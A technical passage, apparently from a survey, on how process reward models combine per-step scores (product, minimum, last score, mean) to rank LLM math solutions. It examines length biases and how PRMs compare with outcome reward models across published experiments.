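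The last score is a poor choice for the answer's score when step scores are conditional. In solution B, the final subtraction 48 − 10 = 38 is correct if we accept the step before it, so a PRM might give it 0.90 instead of 0.10. The product would still be 0.06 and the minimum 0.07, but the last score would be 0.90. Gadetsky and colleagues define their PRM's scores as step correctness but still rank solutions by the last score, with the product as an alternative. Ranking by the last score can work if the PRM keeps returning low scores after an error, although the training objective does little to encourage this.

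The last prefix score is already the probability that the whole solution is sound, so multiplying the prefix scores counts the same uncertainty several times. If the model gives step 3 a 70% chance of being correct and every other step 100%, the prefix scores of a six-step solution are 1, 1, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70. The last score and the minimum are both 0.70, but the product is 0.24. The minimum differs from the last score only if the scores rise at a later step, for example because a check at the end confirms an earlier result.

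Suppose the step scores are values, and after four steps they are 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95. Each value estimates the chance of reaching the right final answer, with more information each time. The last value, 0.95, uses all the information. The product, 0.228, isn't the probability of anything useful, just as multiplying three successive forecasts of rain for the same Thursday doesn't give the chance of rain that day. Zhang and colleagues make this argument against both the product and the minimum for rollout-trained PRMs, and recommend the last score. They add that a PRM used this way no longer serves its intended purpose, because it judges the answer instead of the steps.

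Still, methods that train on rollout labels often use the minimum step score. Wang, Li and colleagues do so, citing Lightman and colleagues, who mainly used the product. *SCAN* (2025), a later method of this kind, also mainly uses the minimum, with the last score as an alternative.

Hard labels limit the damage by pushing most values close to 1, as long as the model still has a reasonable chance of reaching the correct answer. For the four values above, an ideal PRM trained on hard labels would return about 0.996, 0.999, 1.000 and 0.95. The last score doesn't change because a finished solution already contains its answer, and more completions can't alter it. The product of the four scores is 0.946, almost the same as the last score.

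For wrong answers, the lowest step score is often also the last. A failing solution might have scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.03. Zhang and colleagues found that in four publicly available PRMs, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. They see this as a sign that these PRMs score answers rather than reasoning. We would expect this, because at least three of the four were trained on labels based on final answers.

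Taking the minimum ranks a correct solution too low if its early steps scored badly. For example, a correct solution with step scores of 0.10, 0.70, 0.95 and 0.97 has a minimum of 0.10, while a doubtful one with scores of 0.50, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40 has a minimum of 0.40. Using the last score ranks them correctly, at 0.97 and 0.40. An unusual but valid approach can get low early scores because the completer seldom succeeds in finishing a method that it would rarely choose itself.

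In some PRMs, the final score measures something different from the earlier ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on both step labels and outcome labels, so that it judges correctness at the intermediate steps and the whole solution at the final answer. The last score therefore resembles an ORM's score, and taking the product of all the scores multiplies it by the model's confidence in the reasoning. The paper used the minimum score for best-of-N and the product for weighted voting.

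### Separate probabilities for each step

A score can also be the probability that one step is correct, without assuming anything about the others. A judge that checks steps individually might produce scores like this. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), for example, a language model judges each step while seeing the problem and the steps before and after it.

Separate probabilities don't determine the probability that all steps are correct, but they do limit it. The whole solution can't be more likely to be correct than its weakest step, so the minimum is an upper bound. The probability of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the error probabilities, which gives a lower bound:

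$$1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\ \le\ P(\text{all steps correct})\ \le\ \min_i p_i.$$

If the sum is greater than 1, the lower bound is 0. The product always lies between the two bounds and is exact if errors are independent.

For the short solution in the worked example, the bounds are 0.67 and 0.70, so the dependence between steps hardly matters. For the long one, they are 0.50 and 0.95. The upper bound applies if all ten steps are right or wrong together, for example because they all depend on whether the solver has understood the question, and then the long solution is clearly better. The lower bound applies if the errors never occur together, and then the short solution is better. We therefore can't choose between the solutions from the step scores alone.

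A single error invalidates a whole proof, and *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) uses the minimum by default on this "weakest link" principle. This common argument supports the product just as well, because a score near zero at any step also brings the product close to zero. But the product also falls with each additional small doubt, while the minimum reflects only the largest. Several doubts should count for more than one if they concern different possible mistakes. The minimum gives the exact probability that every step is correct only if the step most likely to be wrong is wrong whenever any other step is.

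*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* points out that the maximum has no such justification, because one good step can't make up for an error elsewhere. The maximum does work when the scores measure faults. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* also scores each step for redundancy and takes the maximum of those scores, so one redundant step is enough to mark the whole solution as redundant.

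### How length changes the score

The product of the step scores falls with every step that scores below 1. This isn't in itself a flaw, because longer solutions offer more opportunities for error. If each step of a 100-step solution really has a 99% chance of being correct, given that the earlier ones are correct, the whole solution has a 37% chance of being sound.

Small systematic errors in the step scores compound when the scores are multiplied. If a PRM returns 98% of the correct conditional score at every step, the product for an $n$-step solution is too low by a factor of $0.98^n$, which is 0.82 for 10 steps and 0.13 for 100. For best-of-N, only differences in length between solutions to the same problem matter. A 12-step solution loses 8% relative to an 8-step one, and a 60-step solution loses 55% relative to a 20-step one.

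Overestimates also compound, giving long solutions too much credit. If a PRM scores each step 0.99 when the correct score is 0.97, the product for 100 steps is 7.7 times too high. Either error is possible in practice. Lightman and colleagues observed a slight tendency towards positive labels, although we might expect a model trained on PRM800K to underrate ordinary steps. The dataset consists mostly of solutions that fooled an earlier PRM, and only 14% of those end in a correct solution. Lightman and colleagues also note that using the product instead of the minimum slightly biases scores against solutions with more steps.

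The minimum also has a length bias, because each extra step is another chance for a random error to produce a low score. If all steps are correct but the PRM has an independent 2% chance of mistakenly scoring each one below 0.5, the chance that the minimum falls below 0.5 is $1-0.98^n$ for $n$ steps, or 18% for 10 steps and 87% for 100.

The mean and geometric mean don't rise or fall just because a solution has more steps, but they can still favour short solutions in best-of-N. If errors in the step scores are independent, the error in an average over 10 steps is typically about three times as large as in an average over 100. Best-of-N picks the highest score, so a short solution is more likely to win by luck. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* suggests that averaging is most useful when the step scores are noisy.

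Using only the last step's score avoids accumulating errors across steps, but the result depends on a single prediction. The sum of logits grows with every step that scores above 0.5, so a solution can score higher just because it is longer.

In weighted voting, the size of the products matters as well as how they rank. Suppose three 60-step solutions agree on the right answer, one five-step solution gives a wrong answer, and every step scores 0.98. Each long solution has a product of 0.298, for a total of 0.89, so the short solution wins the vote with 0.90. With the minimum, the totals would be 2.94 for the right answer and 0.98 for the wrong one. If the scores are accurate conditional probabilities, the short solution is more likely to be sound than any one of the long ones. But the product doesn't account for three separate attempts reaching the same answer, and with a weight of only 0.298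 each, their agreement adds little to the vote.

### Splitting the text into steps

All rules except the last score depend on where one step ends and the next begins, so the way solutions are split into steps can change which one scores highest. Lightman and colleagues trained their generator to write one step per line. Zhang and colleagues split at blank lines, and *Right Is Not Enough* joins any step shorter than 12 tokens to the next one.

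Take the long solution from the worked example and merge neighbouring steps. If the scores are ideal conditional ones, the score of a merged step is the product of the scores of its parts:

| Number of steps | Score of each step | Product | Minimum, mean or geometric mean | Sum of logits |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.950 | 0.599 | 0.950 | 29.4 |
| 5 | 0.903 | 0.599 | 0.903 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 0.774 | 0.599 | 0.774 | 2.5 |
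| 1 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.4 |

Every row has the same text and the same total doubt, but only the product stays constant. In the original example, the minimum ranked the long solution above the short one, 0.95 to 0.70. If we treat each solution as a single step, the minimum is 0.599 for the long one and 0.679 for the short one, which reverses the order. The minimum compares the riskiest step of each solution, so it is most meaningful when the steps are of similar size.

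Adding trivial steps can raise a solution's mean and geometric mean. If the short solution contained six more lines, each with a score of 0.99, its mean would rise from 0.918 to 0.961 and its geometric mean from 0.908 to 0.956, because the doubtful step would make up a smaller share of the total. This would put it ahead of the long solution under both rules. Its minimum would stay at 0.70, and its product would fall slightly, from 0.679 to 0.639.

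Real PRMs are less consistent than the table assumes. A PRM that usually gives a plausible step about 0.95 may also give about 0.95 to each half if a developer splits the step in two. The product then falls from 0.95 to about 0.90, and finer splitting lowers it further. It is safest to split new solutions the same way the training data was split.

For prefix scores and values, using the last score avoids most of these problems, because the final step ends where the solution ends, however the rest is divided. A conditional score for the last step covers only that step, so its meaning still depends on where the step begins.

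### Learning the rule from data

Instead of choosing a rule, a developer can fit one. Solutions differ in length, so the inputs have to be summaries that exist for any number of steps. One simple version uses logistic regression:

$$s=\sigma\!\Big(b+a\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i+c\,\log\min_i p_i+d\,n\Big).$$

The developer fits *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* by cross-entropy on solutions with outcome labels. The formula ranks solutions by the product when *a* = 1 and *c* = *d* = 0, and by the minimum when *c* = 1 and *a* = *d* = 0. The length term can also correct a constant bias. If every score is 2% too low, the bias lowers the sum of logarithms by 0.0202 per step, which *d* = 0.0202 cancels when *a* = 1.

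*Inductive Bias Extraction and Matching for LLM Prompts* (2025) uses a comparable method outside step-by-step reasoning. It breaks a task into several questions, scores each one, and combines the scores. For classification tasks, it combines them with logistic regression. For ranking tasks, it compared four rules without learned parameters, and the most effective was to rank the candidates on each question and multiply the ranks. This rule is hard to apply to step scores, because the third step of one solution may not correspond to the third step of another.

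A rule fitted to outcome labels is in effect a small ORM that takes only the step scores as input, so it has the weaknesses of outcome labels. For example, it may penalize long solutions just because hard problems need more steps, unless the developer fits it to pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The rule has only a few parameters, so it probably needs far less data than a full ORM, but it can't recover information missing from the step scores. A developer can also train the PRM through the rule, which changes the step scores as well as how they are combined.

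## Which way of combining step scores picks better answers in experiments?

For most PRMs, selecting answers by the product or the minimum of the step scores gives right answers about equally often, with gaps of less than one percentage point. Using the last score works about as well on most mathematics problems but often much worse on multiple-choice questions. Differences in what the labels mean shift the results in the mathematically predicted direction, but only by about half a percentage point, which is close to the noise.

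### Product against minimum

Lightman and colleagues compared the two rules in 2023. Their GPT-4-based generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and their PRM, trained on human labels, picked one solution per problem. They tried each rule with neutral steps counted as correct and as incorrect:

| Neutral steps count as | Product | Minimum |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | 78.2% | 77.6% |
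| Incorrect | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best result is 391 right answers and the worst is 387, and Lightman and colleagues call the differences minor. In the top row, the product leads by three problems. This lead would be the strongest evidence for the product if the two rules differed in success on only those three problems. Even then, it could easily be luck, because a fair coin comes up heads three times in a row one time in eight.

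The treatment of neutral steps matters less than we might have expected, given that counting them as incorrect can greatly lower the product of the step scores. Best-of-N compares solutions to the same problem, which probably contain similar numbers of routine steps, so much of the penalty would apply equally to each solution and not affect their ranking.

Zhang and colleagues published a much larger comparison in 2025. They tested 11 PRMs on best-of-8, with solutions from two Qwen2.5-Math generators of 7 and 72 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy averaged over seven English-language test sets for eight of the PRMs:

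| PRM | Source of labels | 7B generator: last / product / minimum | 72B generator: last / product / minimum |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Rollouts | 64.1 / 64.2 / 64.5 | 68.0 / 68.1 / 68.0 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Rollouts | 63.9 / 64.2 / 63.4 | 66.6 / 69.4 / 67.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Rollouts | 63.1 / 64.9 / 63.5 | 67.5 / 69.3 / 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Rollouts | 65.4 / 64.3 / 64.9 | 69.3 / 69.5 / 69.4 |
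| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People | 64.7 / 64.9 / 65.6 | 68.6 / 69.4 / 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts checked by a judge model | 66.1 / 67.6 / 67.1 | 69.5 / 69.9 / 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Rollouts checked by a judge model | 68.5 / 69.3 / 69.2 | 70.7 / 70.7 / 70.6 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Final answers only | 58.9 / 62.0 / 63.0 | 68.0 / 67.7 / 69.6 |

Zhang and colleagues also ran every combination on three Chinese test sets, which makes 44 comparisons between the product and the minimum. The minimum had the higher average in 22, the product in 20, and they tied in two.

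The clearest exception is EurusPRM, a pair of closely related models whose step scores come from a model trained only on outcome labels. For both models, using the minimum step score beat using the product of the scores by 0.9 to 4.4 points, with both generators and in both languages.

### How much of a gap could be chance

Zhang and colleagues give no error estimates for these figures, but a later experiment shows roughly how much such scores vary between runs. Gadetsky and colleagues ran best-of-8 with the same 7-billion-parameter generator and ten PRMs, repeating each test with three random seeds. The standard deviation between seeds was typically about 0.8 points on MATH-500, 1.1 on Minerva Math and 0.4 on OlympiadBench.

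If scores on the seven English sets vary independently, each with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.3, and the difference between two such averages has one of about 0.4. The true figure may be lower because two rules applied to the same samples share some of this variation, but the estimate also leaves out variation from the choice of test problems. Roughly, a gap below half a point is weak evidence that one rule is better, and a gap above one point is probably real if it recurs with both generators.

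By this standard, most gaps between the product and the minimum in the table are noise. Choosing a better PRM makes a much larger difference. With the 7-billion-parameter generator and the product rule, the 11 PRMs ranged from 61.6% to 69.3%.

These averages also understate how much the rules differ on problems where the choice can matter. With the smaller generator, about a quarter of the problems had no right answer among the eight samples, so every rule failed on them. GSM8K is so easy for these generators that almost every combination of PRM and rule scored between 95% and 98%. The gaps are wider on some of the harder sets. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the smaller generator, using the product of the step scores got 42.6% on Minerva Math, and using the last step's score got 39.0%, a difference of ten problems out of 272.

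### Why the last score fails on multiple-choice questions

Apart from EurusPRM's, the largest gap in the table between the product and the last score is 2.8 points, for RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B with the larger generator. Most of that gap comes from one of the seven test sets, MMLU STEM, which has multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics. On that set, the product scored 83.4% and the last score 67.1%. Across the other six sets, the gap was only half a point.

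The same was true of most of the other PRMs. On MMLU STEM, the product beat the last score in 20 of the 22 combinations of PRM and generator. On questions from GaoKao, the Chinese university entrance exam, the gap was similar for the two RLHFlow models, with the product ahead by 6.5 to 9.5 points. One of the two GaoKao collections is also multiple-choice.

A likely cause is that the final step of a multiple-choice solution often just names a letter. Suppose the bakery problem offered 18 as option A and 38 as option B. Solution B would calculate 48 − 10 = 38 and end with "the answer is B". This line follows correctly from the one before it, so a PRM that gives conditional scores could rate it highly.

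This problem affects PRMs with every kind of label, even those trained on rollout labels, whose last score is meant to predict whether the answer is right. A possible explanation is that the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow training data come from GSM8K and MATH, where answers are usually numbers or expressions, so a final step that picks a letter is unlike most of the training data. The scores of the earlier steps, which contain ordinary calculations, may then be more reliable, and the product uses those scores while the last rule ignores them. Nobody has tested this explanation in these experiments.

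### Does the best rule follow the labels?

The last score should work best when step scores are values, and the product should work best when they are conditional scores. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues report that the last score was significantly better for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product and minimum were better for PRMs trained on labels from people or a judge model.

Their detailed results support this only in part. Three of the four rollout-trained PRMs in the table did better with the product than with the last score, with both generators. However, those averages include MMLU STEM, which favours the product for other reasons. The next table separates it from the other six sets. It averages the results for the four PRMs trained on rollouts alone, and for the three Qwen PRMs whose labels came from people or had a judge model's agreement:

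| Test sets | Labels | Generator | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Other six | Rollouts | 7B | 63.8 | 63.5 | 63.2 |
| Other six | Rollouts | 72B | 67.1 | 67.0 | 66.8 |
| Other six | People or judge | 7B | 65.4 | 65.9 | 66.0 |
| Other six | People or judge | 72B | 68.4 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| MMLU STEM | Rollouts | 7B | 65.9 | 69.7 | 69.4 |
| MMLU STEM | Rollouts | 72B | 72.5 | 81.3 | 76.6 |
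| MMLU STEM | People or judge | 7B | 72.3 | 75.5 | 75.4 |
| MMLU STEM | People or judge | 72B | 76.9 | 78.4 | 77.5 |

On the other six sets, the last score does better for the rollout-trained PRMs, and the product does better for the others. The differences are in the predicted direction in all four rows, but they are at most half a point. Individual PRMs also break the pattern. For example, RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B was trained on rollouts, but with the smaller generator, the product beats the last score by 1.2 points on these six sets.

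The fairest test compares two PRMs that Zhang and colleagues built from the same language model, one trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels and the other on human labels from PRM800K. On the same six sets, the last score from the rollout-trained PRM beat the product by 1.5 points with the smaller generator and 0.6 with the larger. For the human-trained PRM, the last score led by 0.2 points with the smaller generator and trailed by 0.1 with the larger. The last score's advantage over the product was therefore 1.3 and 0.7 points greater with rollout labels. On the Chinese sets, it was only about 0.1 points greater with either generator.

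The two training sets also differ in their problems and solutions, so the labels may not fully explain the results. The evidence favours matching the rule to the labels, but the gain from doing so is smaller than the loss from using the last score on multiple-choice questions.

### Where the lowest scores fall

Zhang and colleagues checked which step each PRM scored lowest, using all eight solutions per problem from the smaller generator. Four PRMs (Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B and both EurusPRM models) gave their lowest score to the final step in over 40% of solutions. The share was much lower for the two PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released. If the lowest score were equally likely to fall on any step of a ten-step solution, the share would be 10%.

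Even a PRM that estimated values perfectly would have a high share, though Zhang and colleagues take one as a sign of degradation. A wrong solution ends with a value of 0 and a right one with a value of 1, so the share would roughly equal the proportion of wrong solutions. Majority voting was right on 66% of the problems, averaged over the seven sets, which suggests that about a third of the samples were wrong. A share of just over 40% is therefore not far from what rollout labels should produce.

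A high share doesn't imply that the last score is the best rule, either. Both EurusPRM models have a high share, yet the minimum beat the last score by about four points for each of them with the smaller generator. For Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, the two rules were within half a point of each other. The share measures how often the lowest score is on the final step, which is when both rules give a solution the same score. Which rule works better depends on the solutions where the two scores differ, and on how those scores compare with the scores of competing solutions.

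### Two more comparisons

Gadetsky and colleagues compared the last score with the product for a PRM trained without any correctness labels. They used best-of-8 with three seeds and averaged accuracy over MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench:

| Generator | Last | Product |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 24.7 | 23.7 |
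| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.1 | 42.1 |

They conclude that the last score is marginally better and use it in their other best-of-N experiments, following earlier work on test-time compute by Snell and colleagues. But three of the four gaps are no larger than 0.2 points, and the fourth, 1.0 point, has a standard error of roughly 0.6 if we treat the runs as independent. The table therefore gives no good reason to prefer either rule.

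The product did not perform best, though we might have expected it to because this PRM's scores are meant to be conditional. The reason may be that the model is instructed to mark every step after the first incorrect one as incorrect too. A model that follows this instruction gives low scores from the first error to the end, so its last score behaves like a prefix score.

Zeng and colleagues compared the minimum, the last score and the mean for VersaPRM, their PRM for subjects from law to biology. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 128 solutions to each of 2,059 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The minimum gave the largest improvement overall, in both best-of-N and weighted voting, and the team used it for their other reranking tests. They plotted the results but didn't state the size of the gaps or test the product.

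The result fits both explanations of why the last score is weak. VersaPRM learned from labels that stop at the first error, so its scores are conditional. The generator's instructions also made every solution end with "the answer is (X)", which leaves the PRM little to judge in the final step. The mean probably did worse because high scores on other steps offset the low score of a wrong one.

### The rule can change which PRM looks best

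Researchers usually compare PRMs by applying the same rule to all of them, which can favour some over others. In Zhang and colleagues' results with the smaller generator, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beats Skywork-PRM-7B by 2.8 points with the product (67.6% to 64.8%), but by only 0.5 points with the last score (66.1% to 65.6%).

This may have affected the comparison by Gadetsky and colleagues, who ranked solutions by the last score and found that all ten PRMs had average accuracies between 60.0% and 60.8%. On the full MATH test set, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, Zhang and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B average 57.2% with the last score and 59.4% with the product. A PRM that gains two points from a different rule might have stood out if each PRM had used its best rule. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing the rule for each PRM on a separate set of problems before comparing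 the PRMs on the test set.

### Longer solutions and sounder ones

These experiments mostly used short solutions. Zeng and colleagues' training solutions averaged 5.8 labelled steps, not counting steps after the first error, and their test solutions came from the same generator. Length biases can't build up much in solutions this short, but over hundreds of steps they could overwhelm most real differences. A tie between the product and the minimum on short solutions is therefore weak evidence about long reasoning.

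All of the comparisons also measure success by the final answer, while the product of conditional scores estimates whether every step is correct. Zhang and colleagues collected 521 solutions that reached the right answer through a faulty step. Averaged over four sources of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B found the error in 58% of them and Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B in 14%. With a PRM that can find such errors, the product or the minimum would rank these solutions lower. This doesn't improve final-answer accuracy, and it reduces accuracy whenever the solution chosen instead has a wrong answer. For a user who needs sound reasoning, the product or the minimum may therefore be better than these results suggest.

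## Does combining step scores beat a trained outcome reward model?

In mathematics, a PRM trained on many carefully labeled steps picks right answers more often than an ORM does. This advantage disappeared in a 2025 comparison across 14 subjects, where a language model supplied the step labels. An ORM that writes a critique before its verdict performed best.

### A near tie on grade-school problems

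Uesato and colleagues made the first systematic comparison in 2022, on GSM8K. A fine-tuned generator wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a plain vote or a vote weighted by a reward model chose among them:

| Selection | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The PRM's lead in final answers is about nine of the 1,319 test problems. Its lead in the last column is about two of the 200 solutions that annotators checked for each system. The annotators disagreed a lot. The PRM's 3.5% would be 0.5% if both annotators had to find a mistake and 6.5% if only one had to.

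The PRM started as a copy of the ORM, which had been trained on 96 labelled solutions to each of about 7,100 problems, or roughly 680,000 solutions. The PRM was then trained on step labels for 1,560 more solutions. So the experiment measured how much a small number of step labels adds to an existing ORM, and they added very little. They also had less to add than we might expect, because the ORM's predictions already agreed with the step labels 85% of the time.

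### OpenAI's larger comparison

A year later, Lightman and colleagues had step labels on 75,000 solutions, almost 50 times as many, and tested on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. With 1,860 samples per problem, the PRM chose a right answer on 78.2% of the 500 test problems, using the product of its step scores. The ORM reached 72.4% and majority voting 69.6%. The PRM led at every number of samples, and its lead grew with more samples. It also led at all five difficulty levels.

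*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the PRM's advantage at about 8%, which matches the relative increase from 72.4 to 78.2. It estimates that a developer would need about eight times the training compute to get the same improvement.

MATH problems circulate online, so the models might have seen some of them before. Lightman and colleagues therefore also used recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams and the AMC 10 and 12, two American mathematics competitions, all published after they had assembled the training data. With 100 samples per question, the results were:

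| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority voting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The PRM scored highest on every exam. The ORM did worse than a plain vote on all three AP exams, and it beat voting overall only because of the AMC, where it scored 16 points higher. Ignoring agreement among the samples probably hurt the ORM's scores more on the AP exams because the most common answer there was usually right.

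### Separating the labels from the data

The OpenAI comparison doesn't show that step labels caused the difference, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The ORM's training set was more than ten times larger and consisted of ordinary samples. Most of the PRM's training solutions were wrong ones that an earlier PRM had rated highly, which are harder and probably more instructive examples. Lightman and colleagues couldn't simply train the ORM on the same solutions, because so few were right. They tried training it on a mixture of those solutions and ordinary samples, but the ORM didn't improve.

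The ORM's labels also included false positives, which the human step labels largely avoided, so the ORM could have done worse even if knowing where the errors are doesn't itself help.

The small-scale experiment described earlier removed both problems. Its reward models started from base models with roughly 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4, and all of them were trained on the same solutions. The most useful comparison is between the ORM trained on whether the large PRM accepted every step and the small PRM trained on the large PRM's step labels. Both sets of labels came from the large PRM with the same threshold, so the difference between these two models shows the effect of labels that show where the first error is.

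The small PRM clearly beat both this ORM and the one trained on final-answer checks at every training size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem, when each model chose among 500 samples. The location of the first error was therefore useful even for choosing final answers.

This is the best evidence for step labels, though a model supplied the labels in place of humans, and the experiment used only one subject and one family of models.

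The same curves may explain the near tie at DeepMind. In the small-scale experiments, a PRM trained on few solutions did about as well as an ORM trained on many, and the PRM did better when both were trained on many. Uesato and colleagues compared a few step labels with a very large number of outcome labels, so we would expect the two to be close.

### Fourteen subjects, four kinds of scorer

Nearly all of this evidence came from mathematics until October 2025, when *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of reward model under the same conditions. An ordinary ORM and an ordinary PRM were discriminative, meaning that they score a solution in a single reading. The other two were the generative ORM described earlier and a generative PRM, which writes a verdict on each step, stops at the first error, and then judges the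 whole solution.

In mathematics, Lee and colleagues confirmed the earlier ranking. With 16 samples per problem on GSM8K and MATH, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter model the ORM did worse than majority voting. The ORM's labels recorded whether every step was correct, so correct answers reached through faulty reasoning can't explain its poor result. But the ORM was trained on PRM800K, which has few correct solutions, so the comparison probably understates how well ORMs can do.

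They then moved to MMLU-Pro, whose ten-option questions cover 14 areas such as law, chemistry, history and engineering. The training set had about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions, with the step labels that a 70-billion-parameter Llama had produced for VersaPRM. The reward models, built on a 14-billion-parameter model, chose among 16 samples from each of five generators. Accuracy, in per cent:

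| Generator | Majority voting | ORM | PRM (minimum) | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

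Averaged over the five generators, the ORM scored 65.6% and the PRM 65.4%. Changing the aggregation rule didn't help the PRM, which averaged 65.2% with the product of the step scores, 64.5% with the last score and 64.1% with the mean. The generative ORM scored highest with every generator and averaged 69.2%.

Lee and colleagues call the generative PRM uncompetitive. Its average of 65.5% with 16 samples is level with both discriminative models, but it lags with fewer samples, averaging 63.5% with eight, compared with 64.6% for the ORM. It also takes far more compute to run than the discriminative models, so matching them is a poor result.

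The ranking may reflect the labels more than the method. The outcome labels came from an answer key, while the step labels came from a language model that often misjudged steps. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped step labels in PRM800K, the discriminative PRM's verdicts got much worse. They also had Gemini 2.0 Flash relabel the multi-subject data, which replaced about 60% of the step labels. With 16 samples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised the PRM's accuracy from 65.6% to 66.6%, compared with 65.4% for the ORM. The new labels made no difference with four samples or fewer, so the result only suggests that better labels could restore the PRM's lead.

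Writing a critique may not account for the generative ORM's whole advantage. Its training critiques came from QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, so it could have learned some of that model's knowledge, while the discriminative ORM was trained only on right-or-wrong labels. However, the generative PRM also learned from QwQ-32B's critiques and gained nothing overall.

Lee and colleagues attribute the generative PRM's problems to how they filtered its training data. The generative ORM's critiques had to match one label per solution, and 51% passed. The generative PRM's critiques had to match every step label up to the first error, and only 28% passed (13.5% in engineering). This filter removed long solutions most often, so the model trained on shorter solutions than those in the test. Relaxing the filter reduced the length mismatch by about a third but raised accuracy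 with 16 samples by only 0.6 points, so the lost solutions seem to explain only part of the problem.

### Do errors compound with every step?

Lee and colleagues also argue that PRMs are at a disadvantage on long solutions. They analyse the product rule. Let $u_t$ be the true conditional probability that step *t* is correct and $\hat u_t$ the PRM's estimate. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the error in the log of the answer score is

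$$\Delta=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t,\qquad \delta_t=\log\hat u_t-\log u_t.$$

If the errors are independent and average zero, their variances add up. If each step's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the total error has a standard deviation of 0.2 after four steps and 1 after 100 steps. At 100 steps, the product is therefore typically off by a factor of about 2.7. This random error is in addition to the systematic length bias discussed earlier.

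The theorem allows some dependence between steps. It assumes that the per-step errors have an average variance of at least $\sigma^2$, that errors more than *k* steps apart are uncorrelated, and that the covariance of closer ones is never below $-\rho$. The expected squared error then satisfies

$$\mathbb E[\Delta^2]\ \ge\ (\sigma^2-2k\rho)\,T.$$

If $\sigma^2$ is greater than $2k\rho$, this bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. For the generative PRM, it grows faster because the random choice of critique adds variance at each step.

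Lee and colleagues prove an upper limit on an ORM's error that doesn't depend on the solution's length. But their proof assumes that the variance of the ORM's error stays below a fixed limit however long the solution is, which is the point in dispute. An ORM also has more places to overlook a mistake in a long solution, and one that checks steps internally might accumulate errors just as a PRM does. The theorem therefore shows how a PRM's errors can build up, but not that an ORM avoids the problem.

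The theorem also differs from the experiments in that it concerns the accuracy of the product of the step scores, while the experiments ranked solutions, mainly by their lowest step score. Even a large error doesn't change the ranking if it affects all solutions to a problem equally.

The results by solution length partly support the argument. Lee and colleagues sorted solutions into eight groups, from one or two steps up to 14 or more, and classified each solution as right or wrong using a score cutoff of 0.5. As length increased, both PRMs fell behind the ORMs in F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. However, the minimum step score has its own length bias, so a fixed cutoff disadvantages a PRM that scores solutions this way.

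The evidence is weaker for choosing answers. Across 14 subjects, Lee and colleagues correlated each scorer's gain over majority voting with the subject's average number of steps. The correlation was −0.06 for the discriminative PRM, −0.61 for the generative PRM, 0.32 for the discriminative ORM and 0.40 for the generative ORM. With 14 subjects, a correlation must be about 0.53 in size to be significant at the 5% level, and only the generative PRM's is. The discriminative PRM, which the theorem covers most directly, shows no visible trend.

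PRMs also have difficulty with solutions that recover from a mistake, because most PRM training data ends at the first error. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of the solutions contain a faulty step but end in the right answer. Lee and colleagues found that ORMs were better than PRMs at recognizing these solutions as right, and that PRMs got worse at it as the underlying model got larger.

The test doesn't separate solutions that repaired a mistake from those that reached the right answer by luck, which a scorer meant to find sound solutions should reject. But when Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, the ORMs' performance dropped sharply, so the ORMs weren't just recalling the answers.

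### Is outcome supervision statistically harder?

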